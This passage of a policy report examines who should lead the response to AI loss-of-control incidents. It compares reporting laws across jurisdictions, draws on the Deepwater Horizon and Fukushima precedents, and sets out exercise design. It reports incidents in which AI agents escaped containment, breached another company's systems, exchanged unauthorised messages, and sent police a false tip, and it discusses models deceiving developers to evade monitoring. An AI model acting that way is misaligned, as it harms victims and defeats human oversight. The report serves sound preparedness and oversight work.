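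Officials immediately told Anthropic to assist the affected organisations, help patch their systems and prevent a recurrence, according to Clayton's account of the Force's response in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force's leaders also warned all developers that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". A developer has good reason to obey the White House even without a law that requires it. But such pressure works best on a company that wants the government's goodwill, and the warning does not define "delayed".

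Michael is building a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. In November, he told the Force about progress on national reporting standards, according to CNA. The Force is considering making reports mandatory. Its 120-day window began when it adopted its charter on 15 October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Counted from that day, the window closes on 12 February 2027.

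To make disclosure less risky, the Force has also proposed that federal agencies give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report security weaknesses and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). This might reassure a hospital that fears a fine, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue a developer whose model caused the damage. Hoefer observes that a candid report can help plaintiffs and prosecutors as much as people trying to prevent the next incident.

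Other federal groups do overlapping work. In July, the White House announced a group through which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about security weaknesses, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). In November, the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, which includes the FBI. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the task force will coordinate AI investigations and be the department's main contact with the White House group. This coordination could prevent two prosecutors' offices from making conflicting demands of a developer, but the task force deals with law enforcement and does not help a hospital keep running.

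The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA adds voluntary notices to victims. According to National Law Review, a developer should notify any third party whose systems its agent compromised, even if that party was not the final target. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the head of operations at a security firm complains that the document leaves victims exposed. The guidance does tell developers to contact victims, but he is right that its practices are not written for an organisation whose systems an agent has just entered.

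Congress may go further after the November 2026 elections. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that large majorities in both parties support mandatory incident reports to Congress and "kill switches". Wiblin, who advocates stronger rules, acknowledges that overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Reports to Congress would improve oversight, but legislators cannot run an emergency response.

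### Reporting laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law covers four kinds of incident:

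- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

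A "catastrophic risk" is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The breach of Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would have to qualify as deception to be reportable. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages they were not supposed to, but lawyers could dispute whether this deceived the company and how much it increased the risk of catastrophe. The breach, the best-documented AI incident of 2026, may therefore have fallen outside the reporting duty.

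The deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a short deadline does little good unless developers also have a duty to look for incidents. On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip. It went undetected until 28 September, 72 days later, and Anthropic notified the police in early October. Even if SB 53 had covered the event, a report to the state on 13 October, 87 days after the tip, would have been on time.

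New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to report safety incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred. That deadline is much shorter than California's, but the final text otherwise follows California's approach closely.

Neither law lets the office that receives reports suspend a model. California's emergency office must review the reports and publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027. It also coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes, so it would know how to call in other agencies. However, SB 53 does not require it to start a response. Both states can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, which may encourage reporting but will not stop an incident already under way.

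### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission an explicit power to restrict a model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and request access to it, including its source code. It can then ask the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

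Only the Commission can enforce the AI Act for these models. In the FlowGPT exercise, national cabinets considered suspending the model themselves. They would still have their police powers and responsibility for national security, but to use the AI Act they would have to go to the Commission. An exercise with the same scenario should now include a representative of the Commission's AI Office. The Commission would also have an advantage over the cabinets, since suspending the model would not mean admitting that it had backed the wrong national champion.

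Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives the following deadlines for a first report, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved.

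| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cyber-security breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The Act may not cover incidents like the Hugging Face breach, which mostly involved an unreleased research model. It excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that an agent which reaches another company's servers is no longer in a laboratory test, but the developer could reply that nobody intended a real-world test.

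Under the EU's NIS2 Directive on cyber-security, hospitals and cloud providers above a certain size must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, usually to a national response team rather than the AI Office. In the hospital session, that team would know about the break-ins within a day, while the AI Office might wait several days for the developer's report. The AI Act does not give the AI Office the job of helping the hospitals, so someone would have to bring the two reports together.

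### Britain and China

Britain assigns each kind of emergency to a lead government department, which coordinates the others. If it is unclear who should lead, the Cabinet Office has to make sure that somebody does. This works well when the problem resembles a department's normal business, but an AI incident may not. The technology department oversees UK AISI, the health department would be responsible for patients, and the National Cyber Security Centre would advise on the break-ins. Ministers could spend the first hours deciding who should lead, the question that divided the players in the hospital session.

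Britain has no dedicated law that makes AI developers report a loss of control, and UK AISI has no statutory power to demand access to a model. The government does have broad emergency powers under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets it make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, for example by disrupting health services or communications. The regulations can allow officials to requisition property, so they could probably also order a company in Britain to suspend a service. Ministers must show that existing laws are insufficient, and the regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. The government did not use these powers even for COVID-19, preferring new legislation. An order would also be hard to enforce against a developer with no staff or servers in the country.

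China's National Emergency Response Plan, published in February 2025, lists AI safety as a concern alongside hazards such as epidemics and cyber-attacks. The plan is a general framework, and the procedures have to come from more specialised plans. China's reporting deadlines are much shorter than those in Europe or America. Since November 2025, operators of critical information infrastructure have had one hour to report a relatively serious cyber-security incident, and most other network operators have had four.

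Chinese regulators can also inspect generative AI services and order a provider to suspend one that breaks the rules. In an emergency, the State Council, China's cabinet, can approve temporary restrictions on internet traffic in a region. These powers would let officials act quickly, but a one-hour reporting deadline may produce reports from people who do not yet understand what has happened.

### Across borders

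None of these governments can order a company in another country to hand over its logs, so a serious incident may require help from abroad. Axios reported that in September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a wider dialogue on AI. Players in all four runs of Robot Insurgency had wanted such a channel.

Experience with military hotlines suggests that setting up a line is easier than getting the other side to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel would need officials on both sides who are willing to answer and know what they may disclose. In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed to send cyber-incident messages through the centres they already used for notices about nuclear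 weapons. Those centres at least had trained staff on duty at all hours.

A shared exercise could test this without revealing much. For example, each side could send the other an invented notice that an agent was operating from its territory, then measure how long the notice takes to reach someone with the authority to act. In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed international agreements on emergency preparedness, including incident reports and contingency plans. Countries' AI institutes have already tested models together, but those tests were not emergency rehearsals.

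### Powers by jurisdiction

The table shows the legal position in December 2026. The last column shows who must act on a report about a model's harmful behaviour, rather than who receives it.

| Jurisdiction | Demand information | Require notice | Order a model restricted | Enter or seize | Coordinate others | Who must respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | FTC orders, subpoenas and warrants | No general duty for AI control incidents | No clear general power | FBI, with a warrant | FBI, CISA and the intelligence director, for cyber-attacks | FBI and CISA for cyber-attacks; **nobody assigned** for other control incidents |
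| California | Attorney general, through investigations | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | Only through a court or emergency powers | Police, with a warrant | Office of Emergency Services | **Report required, nobody assigned** |
| New York, from January 2027 | Attorney general, through investigations | 72 hours | Only through a court or emergency powers | Police, with a warrant | State emergency officials | **Report required, nobody assigned** |
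| European Union | Commission | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Commission | National police, under national law | National authorities, through EU networks | Commission can demand corrections; **nobody assigned** to lead the emergency response |
| United Kingdom | Courts and existing regulators | No AI-specific duty | Possibly through emergency regulations | Police, with a warrant, or under emergency regulations | Lead government department | Lead department, once it is clear which one that is |
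| China | Internet regulator and police | 1 to 4 hours for serious cyber-security incidents | Internet regulator | Police | Central and local authorities | Authorities named in specialised and local plans |

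## Who should lead when one company controls the system?

Several governments now require companies to report AI incidents but have not decided who leads the response. Oil drilling and nuclear power are useful precedents because both industries have had disasters in which only the company running the site could stop the damage. Officials could give orders, but they lacked the equipment and had too few people who understood it.

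### BP and the Macondo well

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven men. The rig sank two days later, and oil poured from BP's Macondo well on the sea floor until 15 July. BP was the "responsible party" under American law, so it had to stop the leak and pay for the response. A Coast Guard admiral oversaw the work as federal coordinator and gave final approval for operations at the well.

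At first, this approval gave the government little influence over BP's strategy. *Stopping the Spill*, a staff draft from the presidential National Oil Spill Commission, reports that the drilling regulator had at most five employees in Houston to follow BP's work. One of them worked more than 80 hours a week and still missed over half of his scheduled engineering meetings. The employees checked BP's plans for safety hazards but did not judge whether a plan was likely to succeed. When senior officials asked two of them what they would do if the government took over, both said they would hire a major oil company.

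The government also relied on a poor estimate of the leak. On 24 April, BP and the Coast Guard put it at up to 1,000 barrels a day. That figure seems to have come from BP without supporting documents, according to the National Oil Spill Commission's *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*. On 28 April, the government raised the estimate to 5,000, based on a one-page note by a government scientist. The scientist had called the number very rough, yet it remained the official figure for a month.

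Outsiders estimated the flow more accurately with less information. One independent scientist used a Coast Guard map of the slick to estimate 26,500 barrels a day. On 12 May, BP released thirty seconds of video of the main leak, and within a day three academics had produced much higher estimates than the government's. Counting only the oil, they ranged from 10,000 to 50,000 barrels a day. BP replied that nobody could measure the flow accurately. The government later concluded that it had been about 60,000 barrels a day in early May. The Department of the Interior's *U.S. Scientific Teams Refine Estimates of Oil Flow from BP's Well* explains that government scientists refined their figures with pressure readings from the cap that eventually closed the well.

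The low estimate probably affected the response. In late May, BP tried a "top kill", pumping heavy mud into the well to push the oil back down. BP's vice-president of engineering, Paul Tooms, told the inquiry that this was unlikely to work if the flow exceeded 15,000 barrels a day. BP tried it on three consecutive days and failed each time. The company suspected damage inside the well, which made closing it from the top look dangerous, so BP and the government turned to collecting the oil. Several government scientists later thought the top kill had failed because the flow was too strong. If they were right, the low estimate helped to delay the cap.

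BP had a reason to prefer a low estimate of the spill, since American law can set fines by the barrel. But the government had its own reasons to avoid bad news. PBS's *Government Underestimated, Underreported Oil Spill Size* (2010) reports that the White House budget office refused to let federal scientists publish their worst-case estimates. So the data had to reach people who worked for neither BP nor the government. In an AI incident, the developer's logs would be as important as BP's video was.

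### How government scientists gained a veto

On 10 May, President Obama told Energy Secretary Steven Chu, a physicist, to form a team of scientists to work with BP. One member, Richard Garwin, describes the team's task in *Science (and Technology) to Tame a Wild Deep-sea Oil Well* (Garwin, 2010) as supporting "government direction of BP activities". For several weeks, the government gave BP little direction. The scientists had to learn about deep-sea wells and had no formal place in the command structure. Engineers from the national laboratories worked on the eighteenth floor of BP's headquarters, while the regulator and the Coast Guard worked on the third. BP answered questions but volunteered little, so officials had to know what to ask for.

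This changed after the top kill failed. On the night of 28 May, BP's engineers were discussing the failure in private when a regulator and a Coast Guard admiral walked in and said they had a right to be there. In June, the federal coordinator required BP to submit every pending containment decision for review. From 8 July, Admiral Thad Allen, who led the national response, also had to approve key steps personally.

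The scientists used this authority to make BP plan for worst cases and fit the new cap with two pressure sensors accurate to within 2 pounds per square inch (psi). The old equipment could be off by 400 psi. On 13 July, about two hours before BP was due to test the cap, Exxon and Shell warned of new risks, and Allen postponed the test for a day.

Gamma-ray imaging, which Chu suggested, revealed that the well's emergency cutters had not fully closed, according to Scientific American's *How Science Stopped BP's Gulf of Mexico Oil Spill*. But the scientists also made mistakes. Teams from three national laboratories spent days interpreting a pressure gauge that was probably frozen. Tooms complained that the scientists slowed the work. Bud's Offshore Energy (2021), a blog, repeats a report that Chu stopped the top kill over the objections of some BP engineers, and argues that faster pumping would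 have succeeded. Members of the science team and BP executives told the inquiry that the two sides had agreed to stop.

The test on 15 July is the most useful episode for planning a response to an AI incident. Before closing the cap, BP and the government had agreed what to do at each pressure. Below 6,000 psi, BP would reopen the well within six hours, because oil was probably escaping into the surrounding rock. Above 7,500 psi, the test could run for the full 48 hours. Between the two, it could run for 24 hours.

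The first pressure readings were just over 6,600 psi. The science advisers concluded that oil was leaking into the rock and wanted BP to reopen the well, but BP opposed this. A Coast Guard admiral then reminded his colleagues that the agreed rule gave them 24 hours. Overnight, a government scientist in California used a mobile-phone photograph of the readings to build a model that explained them without a significant leak, and the well stayed shut.

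Government scientists had won the authority to overrule the company, but the company was right that evening. Both sides had accepted a rule when they were calmer, and it gave them time to find that out.

### Fukushima and the joint headquarters

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan lost almost all its power after an earthquake and tsunami on 11 March 2011. Its operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had to cool the reactors with whatever equipment still worked. National and local officials were supposed to coordinate with the company at an emergency centre about five kilometres away. But the earthquake had damaged the centre's communications, the building had no filters to keep out radioactive dust, and the staff abandoned it within days.

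Decisions moved to the office of Prime Minister Naoto Kan in Tokyo, where information was poor. The nuclear regulator's officials struggled to answer Kan's questions, and TEPCO's chairman and president were both away from Tokyo when the earthquake struck. The next morning, Kan flew to the plant to push its manager, Masao Yoshida, to release pressure from a reactor.

That evening, Yoshida's staff began pumping seawater into the reactor to cool it. A TEPCO executive at the prime minister's office telephoned and told him to stop, because officials there were still discussing the idea. Yoshida pretended to order a halt, but he had already told his staff to keep pumping. The pumping was necessary, so his disobedience probably prevented further harm. The executive was trying to anticipate what the government wanted, and that is a risk whenever officials supervise a company without making clear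 which actions need their approval.

Early on 15 March, Kan came to believe that TEPCO planned to abandon the plant. He went to its headquarters, told executives they could not leave, and set up a joint government and company headquarters there. TEPCO has maintained that it intended to withdraw only some staff. A private inquiry credited Kan with preventing a disaster, but a commission appointed by Japan's parliament found no plan for a complete withdrawal and criticised his office for interfering at the plant.

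Whoever was right about the withdrawal, the joint headquarters gave officials direct access to TEPCO's staff and its video link with the plant. They could have used both from the first day. By the time they moved in, more than three and a half days after the earthquake, explosions had wrecked two reactor buildings. During an AI incident, officials would need to join the developer's response team within hours.

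The government was responsible for the evacuation, which also went badly. According to the parliamentary commission, only about a fifth of residents in the plant's host town knew of the accident when the first evacuation order came. Dozens of patients from nearby hospitals and care homes died during or soon after the evacuation. Public authorities were the right people to order it, since TEPCO had no authority over residents, but they hadn't prepared to carry it out.

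### Divided roles at American nuclear plants

After its own accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, the United States divided these roles in advance of any future emergency. The company runs the plant and classifies an emergency on a four-step scale, normally within 15 minutes of seeing the signs. It then has 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities. It recommends protective action, such as evacuation, but public officials decide whether to order it.

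If protecting the public immediately requires a departure from the plant's licence in an emergency, a senior licensed operator can approve it without waiting for the regulator. Such a clear rule would have helped Yoshida. The regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), monitors the response and can issue orders, but it doesn't send staff to work the controls.

The company and public authorities must also practise together, usually in a major exercise every two years. The NRC evaluates the company, and FEMA evaluates the state and local response. The NRC can consider serious weaknesses when deciding whether a plant may operate, which gives the company a strong reason to correct them. Since 2025 the NRC has been revising many of its rules under a presidential order, so details may change.

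No American plant has had a major accident since 1979, so there is little direct evidence that this system would work in one. Nuclear planners also have some advantages that AI lacks. They know who lives within ten miles of a reactor, but an AI developer may not know which hospitals use its model. Reactor operators can read temperature and pressure from instruments, whereas an unusual log entry in an AI system may mean either that an agent has escaped or that a test is working. Still, the division of roles does not depend on the technology. The company reports the incident and deals with its source, while someone accountable to the public decides how to protect people elsewhere.

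### Model one: the developer leads

The current American approach comes closest to leaving the developer in charge. The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA relies on developers to prepare and respond voluntarily. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a large role but does not propose that they lead alone. It recommends that developers prepare rapid and flexible containment, write procedures for passing problems to senior staff, and practise them regularly.

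The best argument for this arrangement is speed. The developer's engineers know where the model is running and can stop it without first explaining it to anyone else. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the problem. If a ministry insists on approving the first shutdown, its approval could come too late for the shutdown to work.

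The strongest objection to having the developer lead is its conflict of interest. Suppose suspending a model costs its developer $1 million an hour, and leaving it on would cause $10 million an hour in harm if an alert is genuine. Suspension is worthwhile once the chance that the alert is genuine exceeds 10 percent. But if the developer expects to pay for only 40 percent of the harm, or $4 million an hour, it waits until the chance exceeds 25 percent. At 15 percent, the developer leaves the model on even though suspending it would be better overall.

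The developer also controls much of what the public is told about an incident. The National Interest (2026) criticises OpenAI for taking "so little responsibility" in its first report on the Hugging Face breach. The article argues that human decisions at OpenAI made the escape possible and that the company could have prevented it. It appeared before OpenAI's longer technical report, but the objection to relying on a company's first account still applies.

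Supporters can reply that penalties would narrow the gap between the developer's losses and the public's. A law could also require suspension at a certain level of risk. Neither measure would help while the developer was unaware of the incident, as OpenAI was at first in July. The case for developer leadership is therefore strongest in the first hours after detection, and weak for deciding what the public should know or when the model is safe to restart.

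### Model two: the government leads

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), makes one of the most detailed cases for stronger federal leadership. It recommends making CAISI the federal government's lead agency for AI risks. It argues that AI expertise is concentrated in a few companies, which lack both the national security knowledge and the commercial incentive to manage these risks in the national interest.

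This proposal is mainly about which federal agency leads, and it would not put CAISI in command of a developer's engineers. CNAS also proposes that the White House science office and the National Security Council lead a working group on AI and national security, and that CISA's incident playbooks be updated with help from companies. These roles are sensible, but if an agent escaped overnight, the developer would still need to know which body to call and who could make a decision.

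The best argument for government leadership is legitimacy. Elected governments can weigh the harm to hospitals from suspending a model against the harm the model might do to people if it kept running, and voters can hold them responsible for the decision. Governments can also combine the developer's evidence with secret intelligence. After the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic, an article from the Office of Rep. Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, called for a "kill switch". The US government has limited powers over domestic companies, so it could not count on such a switch in every case today.

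The main practical problem is a lack of expertise. CAISI operates on roughly $10 million a year, compared with about $88 million for UK AISI, according to CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026). American research groups have proposed raising CAISI's budget to between $59 million and $100 million. Without enough staff, CAISI might, like the regulators in Houston, have to ask the developer how to run the response or hire the developer's competitors.

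Funding would help only if it came before an incident. The government gained effective oversight of BP in about five weeks, partly because it could bring in scientists from large national laboratories, but the July incident at OpenAI escalated within hours. CAISI would need technical staff on call, and developers would have to tell them about powerful internal models before an emergency. CNAS therefore wants federal oversight to cover models that a company uses only internally.

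Another objection is that government control has limited reach. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) describes kill switches, export controls and limits on access as "futile", because most apply only within one country and do not affect models that people run on their own machines. This is a strong argument against relying on a kill switch for every incident, but it doesn't rule out having one. The research model behind the Hugging Face breach ran on OpenAI's systems, so an order to stop it could have worked if OpenAI had found every copy.

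### Model three: unified command

In a unified command, the developer and government agencies keep their separate powers but agree on one set of objectives. American emergency services already use this method, and the response to Macondo was formally a unified command. CNAS recommends stronger links and regular tabletop exercises between agencies and companies, and Somani and colleagues recommend better coordination across sectors and countries. These proposals would not create a unified command, but they would make one easier to set up.

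The best argument for shared leadership is that no single body has everything a response needs. In the Deepwater Horizon spill, BP had engineers and ships, the Coast Guard had legal authority, and Energy Secretary Steven Chu's scientists could question BP's assumptions. In an AI incident, the developer would bring its logs and access controls, CISA its contacts with victims, and CAISI could examine the model.

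However, people may disagree about who is in charge. During the Macondo response, the public often thought BP was running everything. The national laboratories had no formal place in the command, and one regulator worked in Houston for more than two months without dealing with their engineers. A committee can also take too long to agree, and an AI agent could copy itself to new servers in the meantime.

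The arrangement would work better if the parties named one official to settle disagreements and listed the actions that the developer can take alone. For example, the developer could always stop an agent immediately but would need the official's agreement to restart it. Everyone else could object, but their approval would not be needed for each step.

Competing developers might also help, since few other people understand the most advanced models. In July 2010, Exxon and Shell raised risks that BP and the government had not considered. But BP's competitors often gave their advice on disorganised calls with thirty or more people. One industry expert discovered only later that he had been talking to Chu. The companies feared legal consequences and rarely saw confidential data, which may have made their advice more cautious and less informed. A contract signed before an AI emergency could settle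 what data rival engineers may see, how they must protect it and whether they can be sued for giving honest advice.

### Model four: control passes at set thresholds

The developer could lead at first and hand authority to a government official if the incident crossed an agreed threshold. The official would then have the right to make decisions, and the developer's engineers would carry them out.

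American nuclear rules are a partial precedent, because a plant's emergency classification triggers specific duties. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. CNAS recommends contingency plans so that the government can act quickly in different AI scenarios, and those plans could include thresholds. Neither Somani and colleagues nor CNAS makes the exact proposal described here.

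The best argument for thresholds is that on 15 July 2010 experienced scientists wanted to reopen the well, even though they had already agreed to wait at the pressure they were seeing. A written threshold can protect a developer from arbitrary interference by limiting when officials may take over. It would also help ministers act against a developer they had backed, like the one in the FlowGPT exercise.

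The strongest objection to a threshold is that the developer usually supplies the measurement. During the Deepwater Horizon spill, a threshold of 10,000 barrels a day would not have been triggered in early May 2010, because the official estimate was 5,000, although the true flow was many times higher. A developer could keep its own figure low by counting only the compromised accounts it had confirmed, or by not looking for more.

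To reduce this problem, governments could use thresholds that outsiders can observe, and treat missing information as a trigger in its own right. The following invented rule would transfer authority if any of these occurred:

- an agent had entered another organisation's systems and might still be active;
- the developer could not establish within two hours whether every copy had stopped;
- hospitals, power companies or other essential services reported serious disruption.

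The second condition would have applied to OpenAI, which took nine days in July to find every copy of its research model that was in use. The two-hour limit is a guess, and exercises should test whether it causes too many false alarms. An official who takes over unnecessarily can return authority the same day, but one who takes over late may have no decisions left to make.

### How the models compare

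The table applies five tests to each arrangement. It assumes today's government capacity, so more staff at CAISI would change some of the results.

| Test | Developer leads | Government leads | Unified command | Control passes at thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Strong on its own model, weaker on public services | Strong on public services and intelligence, weak on the newest models | Potentially the strongest, if each side shares information | Depends on who advises the official |
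| Speed | Minutes, once it detects the problem | Hours or longer | Fast only if the developer can act before discussion | Fast at first, but a handover may cause delay |
| Legitimacy | Weak for decisions affecting the public | Strong if the law gives clear powers | Good if one official is publicly accountable | Good if the government publishes the thresholds |
| Conflict of interest | Serious, because suspension and disclosure cost money | Present if ministers fear embarrassment or funded the company | Each side can challenge the other | Smaller, unless the developer controls the measurements |
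| Open-weight models | Little control after release | Can organise protection but cannot recall copies | Needs cloud companies and defenders as members | Works if thresholds measure harm and not only company logs |

The best arrangement combines a unified command with thresholds. The developer should act first, agencies should join within hours, and a named official should make the main decisions once the incident crosses a threshold. Both historical cases support leaving urgent technical work to the operator and giving officials early access. The evidence for exactly when authority should pass to the official is much weaker.

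Incidents involving open-weight models need a different team. The organisation that published the model can explain how it works and suggest defences, but cloud companies may be the only ones able to stop particular copies. Victims also need capable tools. Developers could approve trusted defenders in advance for emergency access to models with fewer restrictions, so that their requests aren't blocked as Hugging Face's were. However, anyone who stole a defender's account would get the same access.

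### What the armed forces should do

The armed forces should support a civilian response and defend their own networks. They can also provide secure communications, transport, skilled staff and intelligence about foreign attackers. Japan's Self-Defense Forces gave this kind of support at Fukushima, where their helicopters dropped water on a damaged reactor building, though the wind scattered much of it.

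The armed forces should not control a civilian developer's shutdown switch or lead the investigation just because an incident looks frightening. Soldiers have no special knowledge of how a hospital depends on an AI model. The Pentagon may also be a major customer of the developer, so it could have its own reasons to keep a model running. A military attack on the developer or on another country's networks could turn a technical failure into an international crisis. The Coast Guard's leading role at Macondo is not a precedent for using soldiers this way because, although it is an armed service, it also has civilian responsibilities and law enforcement powers.

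If the fault lies in a military AI system, the armed forces are the operator and should stop it, but they have the same conflict of interest as a company would. A CNAS report (2026) on misaligned AI in national security describes how a software error in 1991 stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003, Patriot systems shot down two allied aircraft, killing three service members. These failures are a reason to have investigators from outside the unit that operated the system, even though none involved modern AI.

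### Assigning the jobs

In the United States, a senior CISA official would usually be the most sensible incident coordinator, because CISA already runs exercises with companies and helps victims of cyber-attacks. CAISI should advise on the model, much as Chu's scientists advised on the well. CNAS has instead proposed making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks, but the two approaches are compatible if CAISI leads preparation and CISA coordinates emergencies. For an incident with no hacking, such as an AI agent making unauthorised payments, the president could appoint a coordinator from the Treasury.

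Notification should cover incidents inside the company as well as those that harm outsiders, because an internal escape may be the only warning before an agent reaches a hospital's systems. According to CNAS, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, warns that companies face less pressure to disclose internal incidents.

Whoever investigates an incident and decides whether the system can restart should be more independent of the company than whoever leads the immediate response. CNAS recommends a permanent way to review AI incidents and learn from them. The closest American precedent, the Cyber Safety Review Board, criticised Microsoft's security after a breach in 2023. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in early 2025. The board could not compel companies to give evidence, so a new one would need the power to demand records.

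Experience with nuclear power also suggests that the company should not be the one to decide when to restart. The NRC kept the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island shut for six years after the accident, until 1985. That would be far too long for most AI incidents. A review of a few days might be enough, provided that someone other than the developer decides when there is adequate evidence to restart. In the table, "evidence" means that real incidents or established emergency systems support the assignment, not that anyone has proved it works for AI.

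| Job | Person in charge | Who helps or checks | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Developer's head of monitoring | Victims' security teams and any testing contractor | **Evidence:** OpenAI missed signs, while Hugging Face found the intrusion itself |
| Notification | Developer's on-call incident manager, who calls CISA | CISA alerts CAISI, the FBI and the NSA | **Evidence** for giving the operator this duty; **judgement** for making CISA the single contact |
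| Containment | Developer's incident manager at first; CISA's incident coordinator decides after a threshold | CAISI advises; cloud companies' security heads act on open-weight copies | **Evidence** for immediate action by the operator; **judgement** for the transfer, which would need new legal powers |
| Protection of victims | Each victim's head of security for its network; senior health or emergency official for the public | CISA and the developer provide specific advice | **Evidence** from Hugging Face and nuclear emergency roles; **judgement** for applying this to a widespread AI incident |
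| Public warning | CISA's incident coordinator | Independent experts check the developer's data; local officials pass on instructions | **Evidence** that companies and political offices may understate harm; **judgement** for choosing CISA |
| Investigation | Chair of a new independent review board; FBI agent in charge for suspected crimes | CAISI and outside evaluators such as METR | **Evidence** for outside access; **judgement** for the board's design |
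| Permission to restart | CISA's incident coordinator, on advice from CAISI's director | Developer proves that it has fixed the fault; outside evaluators test the claim | **Evidence** from nuclear power for a separate decision; **judgement** for these roles, which would need new legal powers |

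## How should a joint exercise be designed and judged?

A joint exercise is worth holding only if it can reveal that a plan does not work. Under the American programme described in *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)*, organisers set an objective, choose participants, write a scenario and the events to introduce during play, run the exercise, evaluate it, and correct the faults before the next one. The method suits any emergency, so organisers still have to settle several questions that become awkward when one company controls the system at fault.

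In an invented exercise, for example, a developer in Country A sells AI agents that do office work. Customers give the agents login credentials for particular tasks, and some agents begin using them to enter accounts unrelated to those tasks. This happens at customers in both Country A and Country B. Only the developer can suspend the model that runs the agents, and a hospital network in Country B depends on that model to manage admissions.

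### The objective and the format

Under HSEEP, an objective should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. The manual's example requires a city's staff to issue a public alert about a hazardous spill within 15 minutes of hearing about it. "Improve coordination between government and industry" is a poor objective because no result could show that the players missed it.

For the invented exercise, a good objective would be for one person with the necessary authority to decide, within 30 minutes of learning that the developer cannot stop every affected agent, whether to suspend the model. An evaluator can time this. The time limit should depend on how fast the harm could spread, since participants will learn little if they pick a limit they know they can meet.

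The organisers then have to choose between a discussion and a real-time exercise over live channels. HSEEP suggests a discussion for reviewing a new plan and a real-time exercise for testing whether people can carry it out. A discussion worries a company's lawyers less, while a real-time exercise takes more preparation and occupies staff who may have real alerts to handle.

Even a discussion-based exercise takes considerable money and time. Hays and White (2024), in *Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain*, put the usual price of a cyber-security tabletop run by an outside firm at $30,000 to $50,000, and note that CISA's planning material suggests at least three months of preparation. An exercise across two countries would probably need more of both.

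It makes sense to start with a tabletop and use live channels once there is a written plan to test. HSEEP similarly recommends a series of increasingly complex exercises, each building on the last. Small live tests can come much earlier. For example, a ministry needs only one phone call to check whether anyone answers the developer's emergency number at 3 a.m.

The participants in the invented exercise already have a draft plan, so they hold a functional exercise. They sit in separate rooms and reach one another only through their usual phones and email. Nobody touches the live model. Every message begins with the word "exercise", because a stray email about suspending a hospital's software could cause a real emergency. The organisers also agree how to stop play if a real incident occurs, as HSEEP advises. This is particularly important for a developer, whose players may also be on call that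 day.

### The players

The best players are the people who would be on duty in the first few hours of a real incident, with an executive whom they have to reach by phone. Both are needed because senior executives can commit the company but may not know what suspending a model would involve, while engineers know this but often can't authorise it. The exercise should also check that the company has a deputy with the same authority, in case the executive is on a plane during a real incident.

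Putting everyone in the same room can also discourage disagreement. An engineer may not want to contradict her chief executive in front of a minister. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises in emergencies* cites research by Zhuge and colleagues that lists organisational hierarchy and unequal power among the barriers to practical exercises. Separate rooms help, as does asking people to write down their answers before discussing them.

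The invented exercise has 24 players:

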